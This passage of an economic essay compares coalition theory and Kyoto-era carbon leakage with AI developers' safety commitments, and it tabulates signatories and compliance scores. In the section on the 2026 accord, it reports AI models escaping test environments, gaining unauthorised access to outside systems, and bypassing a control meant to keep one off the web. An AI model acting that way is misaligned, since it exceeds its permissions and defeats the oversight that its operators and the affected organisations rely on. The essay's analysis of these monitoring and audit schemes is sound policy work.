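The small number of developers favours cooperation. Three members would be a tiny share of the world's 200 countries but a majority in an industry of five. By the same formula, three developers out of five would achieve 30% of full restraint, a ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.22. Each developer's choice is also more visible and has more effect on the rest. d'Aspremont and colleagues concluded that a cartel's stability depends mainly on how much difference one firm's departure makes.

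In a small industry, developers are also more likely to look ahead. If they expect one departure to lead to another, a group of all five is stable, for the reason given above. But this holds only if the others would react to a departure. A developer that everyone expects to keep its safeguards whatever its rivals do gives them no reason to join or stay.

Differences in size among participants could make a coalition larger or smaller. Harstad reports that differences between countries often make coalitions smaller. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, cites later work by Barrett and by McGinty that found potentially larger coalitions when costs and benefits differ. Grabisch and colleagues describe a less encouraging result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, in which large coalitions form only if they include countries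 that contribute little. Similarly, if small developers sign an AI commitment that mainly restrains the largest ones, the list of signatories could grow while total risk hardly changes.

Countries can deal with such differences by paying each other. In their 1993 paper, Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments could bring more countries into a coalition, and even all of them, if some form of commitment backed the payments. Companies would find this harder, because competition authorities might treat paying a rival to hold back a product as an illegal cartel.

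On the other hand, companies can sign contracts. Barrett notes that where cooperation between firms is legal, courts can enforce it, so the agreement doesn't need to enforce itself. A contract could stop a developer from abandoning its commitments, but it couldn't make a developer sign.

Competition for customers makes a coalition harder to sustain. In the climate game, an outsider gains only from the members' cleaner air. An AI developer that stays outside might also win business from members whose safeguards slow them down or annoy users, though how much is an empirical question. In the group of three, a member gets exactly 2 whether it stays or leaves, so any extra profit from leaving would reduce the group to two. Among five farsighted developers, a small extra profit would reduce the stable group from five to four. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro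 and Marchiori, 2004) makes the related point that free-riding on climate agreements becomes more tempting if outsiders respond to members' cuts by emitting more.

A catastrophe could also destroy the developers themselves. In the basic game, greater exposure to this risk raises c, the value of other developers' restraint. A higher c increases how much each member does but doesn't affect the number of members.

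The result changes if a single disaster would end everyone's profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that two purely profit-seeking AI firms can sustain a slower pace without any agreement when the danger is high enough, but they race when it is low.

Even if every developer joined, companies would weigh only their own losses. Suppose each of five developers would bear 1% of the harm from a catastrophe. A coalition of all five, acting in its members' joint interest, would take account of only 5% of the harm. A climate agreement among all governments would come much closer to counting everyone's losses. Full adoption on terms the developers choose could therefore leave most of the danger in place.

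Secrecy is another obstacle. Barrett argues that countries with enough reason to join an agreement also have enough reason to comply with it. Harstad is less optimistic, because a member that cheats in secret benefits from the others' full effort until they find out, whereas a country that openly stays out sees them do less from the start. Harstad's argument seems to fit AI better, because outsiders can't easily see what a developer is training or how carefully it tests. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while.

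## Carbon leakage and the record of the Kyoto Protocol

In the coalition models above, outsiders emit as much as they would have without the coalition. In practice, limits in one group of countries can raise emissions in the others. Economists call this increase carbon leakage, and it was among the main objections to Kyoto.

### The leakage rate

Suppose a coalition's limits reduce its members' emissions by C tonnes, and outsiders emit O tonnes more as a result. The leakage rate L and the effect on the world are:

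**L = O ÷ C**

**net reduction = C − O = C × (1 − L)**

If members cut 100 million tonnes and outsiders add 25 million, the leakage rate is 25% and world emissions fall by 75 million tonnes. At a rate of 100%, world emissions do not change, and above 100% they rise. The rate is negative if the coalition's limits lead outsiders to emit less too. At a rate of −10%, a cut of 100 million tonnes by members lowers world emissions by 110 million.

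An increase in emissions in countries without limits counts as leakage only if the limits elsewhere caused it. Most of the growth in China's emissions would have happened without Kyoto because its economy was growing so fast. Nobody can observe what countries without limits would have emitted if Kyoto had not existed, so every leakage rate depends on an estimate.

Leakage rates can be high even for a single small country. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates that a Danish carbon tax would have a leakage rate of about 70%, so global emissions would fall by only 30% of Denmark's own reduction. The cause is EU climate policy, which sets a shared cap on emissions and lets firms in other member states use the permits that Danish firms no longer need.

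The proportionality ratio depends on the leakage rate, L. An agreement that includes everyone has no leakage. If members' share of the problem is measured by their share of emissions, and they cut by the same percentage as they would under full participation, the ratio is 1 − L. With 25% leakage, a coalition that produces 60% of emissions delivers 45% of the full benefit. If members also cut less because the coalition is small, the ratio is reduced by both effects. With the same 25% leakage, the ratio of 0.6 in Nordhaus's model would fall to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

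### How limits in one country affect emissions in another

The best-known channel is lost production. A carbon price makes steel from inside the coalition more expensive, so some buyers switch to steel from outside. At first, existing foreign plants produce more. Later, companies may build their next plant abroad, which economists call investment leakage.

How much leaks this way depends on how members cut emissions. Suppose a steel industry cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes, 80 through cleaner furnaces and 20 through lost sales. If foreign plants replace all the lost sales and emit 50% more per tonne of steel, they add 30 tonnes, a leakage rate of 30% that comes entirely from the lost sales.

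Cheaper fuel can cause leakage even if no factory loses a customer. When a large coalition burns less coal, the world price falls and outsiders burn more. Suppose that for every dollar the price falls, outsiders burn d more tonnes and mines produce s fewer. The coalition's cut must equal d + s, so the leakage rate is d ÷ (d + s). If d is 1 and s is 3, the rate is 25%. If mines sell the same amount at any price, s is zero and the rate is 100%. In most models that include both lost production and cheaper fuel, cheaper fuel causes more of the leakage. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) note in their review of the evidence, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, that this makes fuel exporters especially valuable coalition members.

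Outsiders may also relax their own efforts to cut emissions. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, distinguish this free-riding from leakage through prices and from an income effect, which arises because richer countries tend to want stricter environmental policy. Free-riding occurs only if each extra tonne of emissions does more damage than the last. In that case, members' cuts reduce the damage from an outsider's next tonne, so the outsider has less reason to limit its emissions.

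For example, suppose the harm an outsider suffers from one more tonne rises by 0.1 with each tonne the world emits, while its benefit from emitting another tonne falls by 1 with each tonne it emits itself. If members cut 11 tonnes, a single outsider responds by emitting one more. Ten such outsiders would together offset half of any cut. Outsiders don't respond this way in Harstad's version of the participation game, because every tonne does the same harm.

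Clean technology can counteract leakage. A carbon price gives firms a reason to invent cleaner methods, and outsiders may adopt those methods because they save money. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) uses a model to show why the result may depend on the level of the price. At a low price, a multinational moves a little production abroad and does not invest in new technology. At a higher price it invests, and the improvements spread to its plants in other countries, so emissions there can fall as well. At a very high price, so much production leaves that the firm has less reason to invest, and leakage becomes positive again.

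Leakage can also be negative without any new technology. If a multinational can't easily move production, the carbon price makes its products more expensive everywhere, and its worldwide sales and emissions fall. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) describes another theoretical case, in which foreign competitors respond to their rivals' higher costs by raising prices instead of output.

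### What the models predict

Most advance estimates of carbon leakage come from computable general equilibrium models. These models represent each country's industries as buyers and sellers of one another's goods, and start from conditions that match real trade data. The modeller then imposes a carbon limit on some countries and calculates the new prices, output and emissions.

Chen and colleagues collected 217 estimates of leakage under emissions trading from 25 modelling studies. The estimates range from −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%. Part of this variation comes from differences in the policies studied. The estimated rate falls by nearly five percentage points when the coalition covers another tenth of world emissions, and by about nine points when there are measures against leakage, such as border charges. In one study that the review cites, leakage through lost production falls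 from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts, because much of the production would otherwise move there.

Large coalitions therefore have two advantages over small ones. They reduce more emissions directly, and they lose a smaller fraction of the reduction.

Most models put leakage under Kyoto between 5% and 40%. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) is the outlier, with a highest estimate of 130%. At that rate, a cut of 100 tonnes in the industrialised countries would raise world emissions by 30 tonnes.

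Two assumptions matter most here. Many models assume that buyers regard steel from different countries as different products, so each country keeps some customers even if its price rises. They also assume that a plant's cost per tonne doesn't depend on its output. Babiker instead modelled energy-intensive industries as a few large firms whose cost per tonne falls as output grows. When a plant loses customers, its cost per tonne rises and it loses more customers, while its foreign rival's cost falls. If buyers also care little where their steel comes from, a modest carbon price can push much of an industry abroad. According to Misch and Wingender, Babiker's leakage estimates range from 25% to 130%, depending on market structure and how readily buyers switch.

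Moving a factory unchanged can't push leakage above 100%. For that to happen, the replacement has to emit more per tonne of output, as it could with old technology in the outside countries, or something else, such as cheaper fuel, has to raise emissions abroad as well. But heavy industry is slow to move, and Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, points out that many things besides carbon costs influence where firms produce. The 130% figure is better read as a warning about what could happen in a concentrated industry with nearly identical products than as a forecast for Kyoto's five-year commitment period.

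### What happened to trade after Kyoto

*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) was the first study to measure Kyoto's effect on leakage after the fact. It estimated the carbon content of trade, meaning the emissions from making imported goods. A car's carbon content, for example, includes emissions from the car factory and from the steelworks and power stations that supplied it. The study combined trade statistics with tables of what each industry buys from the others and data on each industry's emissions. The data covered 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007.

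Countries chose whether to accept a target, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. A former communist economy that was already replacing its dirtiest factories could join at little economic cost. A country whose main competitors had no limits had a reason to stay out, which is roughly what the United States argued. Differences in trade after ratification might therefore reflect the reasons for joining as well as the effect of joining.

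Aichele and Felbermayr dealt with this by comparing each country's trade with different partners in the same year. Suppose France's imports of carbon from China, which had no target, grew faster than its imports from Poland, which had one. A French recession or change of government can't easily explain that difference, because it would affect trade with both partners. Their statistical model includes a separate term for every country in every year, which removes the effect of anything that changes all of a country's trade equally.

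On this measure, a committed country's carbon imports from an uncommitted one were about 8% higher than they would have been without the commitment. Imports also contained about 3% more carbon per dollar. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), an earlier version with fuller results, estimates the increase in carbon imports at 2% using year-to-year changes and at 10% using four-year averages before and after ratification. The increase was largest in industries such as basic metals and paper.

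Only part of the 8% is leakage in the ordinary sense, because the method measures the gap between committed and uncommitted partners, which also widens if committed countries' exports become cleaner. When the 2011 version estimated the two sides of trade separately, with weaker controls for why countries joined, commitment had no clear effect on a country's imports, but it reduced the volume of its exports by about 10% and their carbon content per dollar by about 8%. The lost exports suggest that production moved to other countries, while the cleaner exports are a success of the policy. When the study held each industry's technology at its 2000 level, the main effect fell from 8% to 5%.

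The 8% figure measures only how much imports rose, so it isn't a leakage rate, which also depends on how much members cut at home. In an earlier article on VoxEU, the same two economists estimated that Kyoto added 84 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to committed countries' imports in 2005. Their estimates of domestic savings ranged from 0 to 9%, depending on the statistical model. The extra imports equalled about 40% of the savings at their middle estimate of 2.85%, and 12% at the highest plausible estimate. The leakage rate is therefore uncertain even if the figure for imports is right.

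### Emissions at home and emissions from consumption

A companion study, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012), examines whole countries. A country's carbon footprint is its domestic emissions, plus the emissions from making its imports, minus the emissions from making its exports. If a country closes a steelworks and imports the same steel from an equally dirty plant abroad, its domestic emissions fall but its footprint stays the same.

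The study compared averages for 1997 to 2000 with averages for 2004 to 2007, before and after the years when most countries ratified. Domestic emissions per person rose by 4% in committed countries and 20% in the others. To separate the effect of Kyoto from the reasons for joining it, the study used three factors assumed to make a country more likely to ratify without directly affecting its emissions. The first was membership of the International Criminal Court, on the theory that governments that like multilateral treaties tend to join both. The others were the membership of nearby countries and past population growth.

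According to these estimates, Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7% but didn't reduce carbon footprints. The ratio of net carbon imports to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. The study concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions, which would mean a leakage rate of about 100%.

That conclusion is stronger than the data can support. The central estimate in the study's 2011 manuscript is that footprints rose by 6%, and the stated significance level implies a 95% range of roughly −3% to +15%. That range makes it unlikely that footprints fell as much as domestic emissions did, but they may have fallen slightly. The sample also includes only 40 countries. When the study excluded the eight former communist countries, it no longer found any reduction in domestic emissions, and footprints rose by 12%.

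Estimates from the court-membership method could include ordinary growth in trade as well as any effect of Kyoto. China joined the World Trade Organization just before most countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports then grew rapidly. If the court's members were also the countries best placed to buy more Chinese goods, their imports from China would have grown faster even without Kyoto. Leaving China out of the sample barely changed the results, but the other countries' imports still included Chinese goods.

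The data in both Kyoto studies also end in 2007, a year before the targets took effect, so they show how countries behaved after ratifying, in anticipation of the limits. Misch and Wingender report a related criticism from other economists that it is unclear how the treaty would have changed trade. Kyoto set national targets, so the studies can't compare industries that faced a strict limit with industries in the same country that didn't.

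### The European emissions trading system

The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) makes such comparisons possible. It started in 2005 and covers about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions, mostly from power stations and heavy industry. Each covered plant must hold a permit for every tonne it emits and can buy or sell permits. Smaller plants are exempt, so researchers can compare similar firms with and without the obligation.

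Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used data on 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which owned plants in the system. These companies already had plants outside Europe, so they could move production more easily than most. The researchers found no shift of emissions out of Europe and ruled out a leakage rate above 14%. Firms in the system reduced their emissions outside Europe too, which is negative leakage. The study couldn't detect leakage between companies, such as when a European steelmaker loses customers to an Indian one.

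Studies of trade, which would pick up that kind of leakage, also found little of it. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence of it in trade flows, whether measured by value or carbon content. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, found that French firms in the system didn't increase their imports relative to other firms.

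These results could mean that leakage is a minor problem, or that the policy was too weak to cause much of it. In the system's first three years, the cap was so generous that permits were very cheap. Later, industries at risk of leakage received many permits free, which protected them from much of the cost. Umweltbundesamt says that low prices and these protective measures can explain why studies have found so little leakage. If so, the leakage rate could rise as permits become scarcer.

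*Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025), a study of French manufacturers, supports this explanation. It examined what firms bought instead of what regulated plants emitted, comparing imports of materials that the ETS covers, such as steel, cement and glass, with imports of other materials. For the average firm, the ETS raised the non-EU share of covered materials from 29.7% to 34%. The shift became statistically significant only from 2013, whereas Naegele and Zaklan's data ended in 2011.

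Leakage can occur even when carbon prices are low. Permits in China's regional pilot systems cost only about $5 a tonne on average, yet Chen and colleagues cite studies which found that regulated firms moved emissions to sister companies outside the pilot regions. But regional systems don't always cause leakage. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies also reduced emissions at plants that the local systems didn't cover.

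Leakage may show up first in investment. When Chen and colleagues pooled the most reliable studies, the average effects on goods trade and on emissions moving within firms were close to zero and not statistically significant. But they found a clear effect on where firms invest, in both Europe and China. A company may keep running its existing plant while building the next one elsewhere. *Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) uses firm-level data to study this decision. According to the review, an earlier version of the study found investment leakage mainly in polluting industries, with a small overall effect.

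Electricity comes closer to the tipping Babiker modelled, because power from one plant is a perfect substitute for power from another. After a group of north-eastern US states put a price on power stations' emissions, gas plants in neighbouring states generated more, according to several studies in the review. In models of California's system, leakage was about 45%. Leakage seems to depend heavily on how easily buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. An AI developer's customers can switch without waiting for new plants to be built, so the low rates for European industry may be a poor guide to how they would react.

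### Leakage rates from energy prices

Carbon prices have varied too little in most countries to show what effect a high price would have. Misch and Wingender instead used energy prices, which differ much more between countries, largely because of taxes. Their data covered 38 countries and 21 industries from 2005 to 2015. For each industry, they estimated how emissions and the carbon content of trade changed with the price of energy.

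Their estimates show how to calculate a leakage rate from trade data. The fifteen countries that made up the EU before 2004 emitted 1,384 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the industries covered. If energy prices rise by 10%, these emissions fall by about 5.2%, or 72 million tonnes. The carbon in exports, 298 million tonnes, falls by about 3.2%, or 9.6 million. The carbon in imports, 790 million tonnes, rises by less than 0.2%, or 1.2 million. If consumption outside these countries stays the same, foreign producers replace the lost exports and supply the extra imports, which adds 10.8 million tonnes to their emissions. The leakage rate is this increase divided by the 72 million tonne reduction, or 15%.

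The average leakage rate across individual countries was 25%. Rates were higher in small economies that trade a lot, such as Austria (38%) and Norway (42%), than in the United States (7%) or China (14%). The fifteen EU countries had a lower rate as a group than most had individually because much of their trade is with one another.

These rates leave out leakage caused by lower fuel prices, since the method assumes that consumption abroad doesn't change. That probably makes them too low, particularly for large economies whose demand can move world prices. They may also miss the effect of clean technology that takes longer to spread, which would make them too high.

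Newer work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives similar figures. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* covers manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3%, but high rates in small economies and in industries such as basic metals raised the average to 14%. Carbon taxes and emissions trading increased the volume and carbon intensity of imports, while direct regulation and subsidies for clean technology tended to make imports cleaner. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, estimates that leakage through trade offset about 13% of the emissions cuts that cement and steel plants made in response to carbon prices.

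### Compliance, surplus allowances and Canada

All of Kyoto's full participants complied in the first period, but nine needed purchased credits to do so: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Together, the nine countries' emissions exceeded their targets by only about 1% of the average annual emissions that Kyoto capped.

As a group, the members kept their emissions far below their collective limit, by 2.4 billion tonnes a year according to Shishlov and colleagues. Most of this gap arose because much of Soviet-era heavy industry collapsed soon after 1990, for reasons unrelated to climate policy and years before governments negotiated the treaty. Kyoto measured targets against 1990 emissions, so Russia, Ukraine and other countries in the region received allowances for far more than they were going to emit. This surplus, which critics called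 "hot air", amounted to about 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

A country could buy these allowances and meet its target without anyone reducing emissions. Suppose a government had to cut 100 tonnes, cut 60 at home and bought surplus allowances for the other 40. With 15% leakage, global emissions would fall by 60 × 0.85 = 51 tonnes. Most of the surplus went unused in the first period, as the gap of 2.4 billion tonnes implies, but its existence shows how little the treaty required of its members as a group.

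Without the surplus, the group would still have met its target, but only by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year. Favourable rules for counting forests and land use added another 0.4 billion to the margin. If the United States and Canada had taken part, their emissions would have reduced the margin by 1 billion. Shishlov and colleagues stress that none of these factors on its own would have put the group over its limit. If the three effects can simply be added together, however, they total 3.6 billion tonnes, well above the 2.4 billion margin.

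Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002 and promised to reduce its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose instead. In December 2011, the government announced that it would withdraw. The treaty required a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended. Canada therefore did not have to buy credits to cover the gap and was never formally found to have missed its target.

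A country that missed its target faced a tighter limit in the next period, but it could escape this penalty by leaving. Canada's departure left the other countries' targets unchanged, so Canada continued to benefit from whatever cuts they made. This matches the fixed-pledge case in the participation game, where members cannot make a country worse off for leaving. Perfect compliance among the remaining countries is weak evidence of how well Kyoto enforced its limits, because the member furthest from its target had left and the United States had never joined.

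### How far below proportional?

If members' cuts were otherwise as large as they would have been under full participation, leakage alone would give these proportionality ratios:

| Evidence | Leakage rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr, footprint study | about 100% | about 0 |
| Aichele and Felbermayr, middle estimate of domestic savings | 40% | 0.60 |
| Misch and Wingender, fifteen EU countries | 15% | 0.85 |
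| OECD, average for manufacturing | 14% | 0.86 |
| Aichele and Felbermayr, highest plausible domestic savings | 12% | 0.88 |

The energy price and manufacturing estimates in the table come from larger datasets and don't depend on explaining why countries joined a treaty, though they don't measure Kyoto itself. Together with the weak evidence of leakage from the ETS, they make a ratio between 0.6 and 0.9 more plausible than zero. The true ratio could be lower if cheaper fuel led countries without targets to burn more, an effect none of these estimates captures well, or higher if clean technology spread to those countries.

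Leakage explains little of the growth in world emissions. Annual emissions grew by 7.2 billion tonnes between 1995 and 2007, and the 84 million tonnes of extra imports that Aichele and Felbermayr estimated for 2005 are about 1% of that. Kyoto's limited coverage and modest targets mattered much more. The countries bound by its targets produced 42% of the world's carbon dioxide from fuel in 1990, so an average cut of 5% would have lowered the world total by only about 2%, even with no leakage.

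The treaty's own contribution to that 2% is harder to estimate. The Soviet collapse had already reduced emissions before Kyoto existed, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced them again during the commitment period. The EU introduced its emissions trading system partly to meet its Kyoto target, but might have adopted some climate policy anyway. Without knowing how much the treaty reduced members' emissions, economists can't calculate a reliable leakage rate, even if they know how much it raised emissions elsewhere. Free-riding is even harder to isolate, since a country that would have had weak climate policy anyway looks the same as one that relaxed its policy because others were acting.

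## Which AI developers have committed to what, and how far they comply

AI companies have signed several sets of safety commitments since 2023, each with its own members and terms, whereas Kyoto had a single list of countries with targets.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden White House secured the first large set of voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. xAI and the Chinese developers did not sign.

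The companies made eight promises. They would have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, guard unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported security holes. The other four concerned public trust: marking AI-made audio and images, publishing what models can and can't do, studying risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

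The July version of these promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company well behind OpenAI could have signed it without having any model it covered. For the September group, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

Companies faced no penalties for breaking their voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House also created no way of monitoring what companies did. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments.

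### Seoul, Brussels and Beijing

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more, including Nvidia, joined later. Besides American companies such as xAI, the signatories include Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Z.ai of China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, did not sign.

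The signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A company that missed the deadline or set itself a very lax risk threshold faced at most bad publicity.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, let outside evaluators test it in most cases, and report serious incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. The European Commission's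 August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act. The Act allows fines and also binds developers that haven't signed the code, including Meta.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai, signed safety commitments drawn up by a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and study the risks of newer systems. Much of this resembles the American text of 2023. The Chinese text has no counterpart to the Seoul promise to stop work on a model that remains too dangerous, and it sets no penalties of its own. DeepSeek and Alibaba have thus made safety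 commitments, though weaker ones and to a different audience.

### The White House accord of September 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other developers met officials at the White House to discuss how the government would review frontier models. The meeting produced a voluntary framework, but the government has kept its contents private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so outsiders can't measure its adoption.

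The accord that followed on 29 September is public and about a page long. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though "super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. It has four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems nobody told them to enter.
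2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the fixes happen.

Suppose a model under test escapes its closed environment and reaches the internet. The first layer should detect this. If it doesn't, the internal team should discover that the alarm is faulty, and if the team misses the fault, the auditor should find it. If managers know about the fault and don't fix it, the auditor should tell the board committee. Each layer is meant to catch failures in the ones before it, so the scheme depends heavily on how independent the auditor and the board committee are.

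The example resembles incidents that developers had already reported. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Trump AI accord. Microsoft and Amazon didn't, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed to it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated a draft beforehand, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. By this account, Meta was the chief architect of the American accord, a year after it refused the European code. The text was written to attract signatures, and Zuckerberg described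 it as "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

Much of the accord required little change. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies. Controls that are in place can still fail. Deutscher cites OpenAI's disclosure that the model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

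The accord contains no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It's not obvious how they would do that. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but no company's duties depend on whether the others perform theirs. Deutscher quotes the signatories' statement of principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In the participation game, these are fixed pledges, so a company that drops out loses nothing that the others provide.

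None of the accord's four layers limits the pace of development. A company could pass every audit while training larger models faster than before. A board committee might delay a release until engineers had fixed a fault, but the accord sets no level of risk at which a company has to stop. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". The Trump adviser David Sacks treated it more as if the work were finished.

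There was also no timetable until early December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

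The group was still the same six companies on 6 December, with xAI now listed as SpaceX. None of the deadlines had arrived, so there was no compliance to measure yet. When they do, the easiest check will be whether each company has hired an auditor. It will take longer to learn whether the auditors find anything, because the audits have no completion date.

### How far companies kept the promises of 2023

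Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories had kept the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 indicators based on the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats or reports its models' limitations. A company received one point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence, and zero if they didn't. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest, and vague wording was a main cause of the disagreements.

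The average company scored 53%. The companies' documented actions add up to about what they would if eight or nine of the 16 had kept every promise and the rest had done nothing.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Apple | 13% |

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The scores printed for individual companies give the September group a slightly lower average, 42.9%, probably because Adobe's score is misprinted as 36.7%. If Adobe scored 50%, all the study's averages match the individual scores.

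The first group's two extra months to publish seem unlikely to explain its higher scores, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect instead that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. A similar gap separates members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, from the rest (74% against 41%). If Wang and colleagues are right, the companies that signed first had the least to change, as in the five-developer example where the safest join first. A high score would then be weak evidence of what the commitment achieved. The study wasn't designed to measure that, since it doesn't estimate what the same companies would have done without signing.

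Companies scored highest on commitments that required nothing of them or helped sales. All 16 described their models' capabilities, as any seller would. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Palantir got 11 of the 30 points (37%), four of them for watermarking. Without that commitment, it would have 7 of 26 (27%).

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The study's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure is impossible because the other five companies each got at most two of the three available points. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list.

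These scores may be too low. Companies had promised to publish only some of this information, and a sensible company may keep its defences against theft secret. A zero therefore means that researchers found no public proof, which doesn't establish that the company broke a promise. In other respects the scoring was generous, because Wang and colleagues credited a company's efforts even where its other behaviour conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

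### Published frameworks and company grades

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because anyone can see whether the document exists. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025. All twelve had signed at Seoul, so 60% of the 20 signatories had done the simplest thing they promised. The twelve included the eight large American developers. Signatories without a published policy included Z.ai, Mistral, Samsung and IBM.

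The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people.

An organisation that campaigns may choose strict criteria, so the ranking is more informative than the grades. Three of the four companies with a D had signed at Seoul, and the fourth, DeepSeek, hadn't, so the panel rated the weaker signatories about the same as a company that hadn't signed. The top three companies stood out far more, as they did in the study of the White House promises.

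### What share of the industry has adopted?

Any count depends on which companies are treated as part of the industry. The table covers twelve developers of large general-purpose models, eight American and four Chinese. This selection is debatable, since it includes Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and omits Mistral, which could also qualify.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code (August 2025) | Accord 2026 |
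|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta, Nvidia | yes | yes | no | yes |
| xAI | no | yes | safety chapter only | yes |
| Z.ai | no | yes | no | no |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | no | no | no | no |
| **Share of the twelve** | **58%** | **75%** | **42%** | **50%** |

Adoption is partial, and the non-adopters are companies somewhat behind the leading three. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest public models, have signed all four texts, so adoption is complete if "frontier developer" means only those three.

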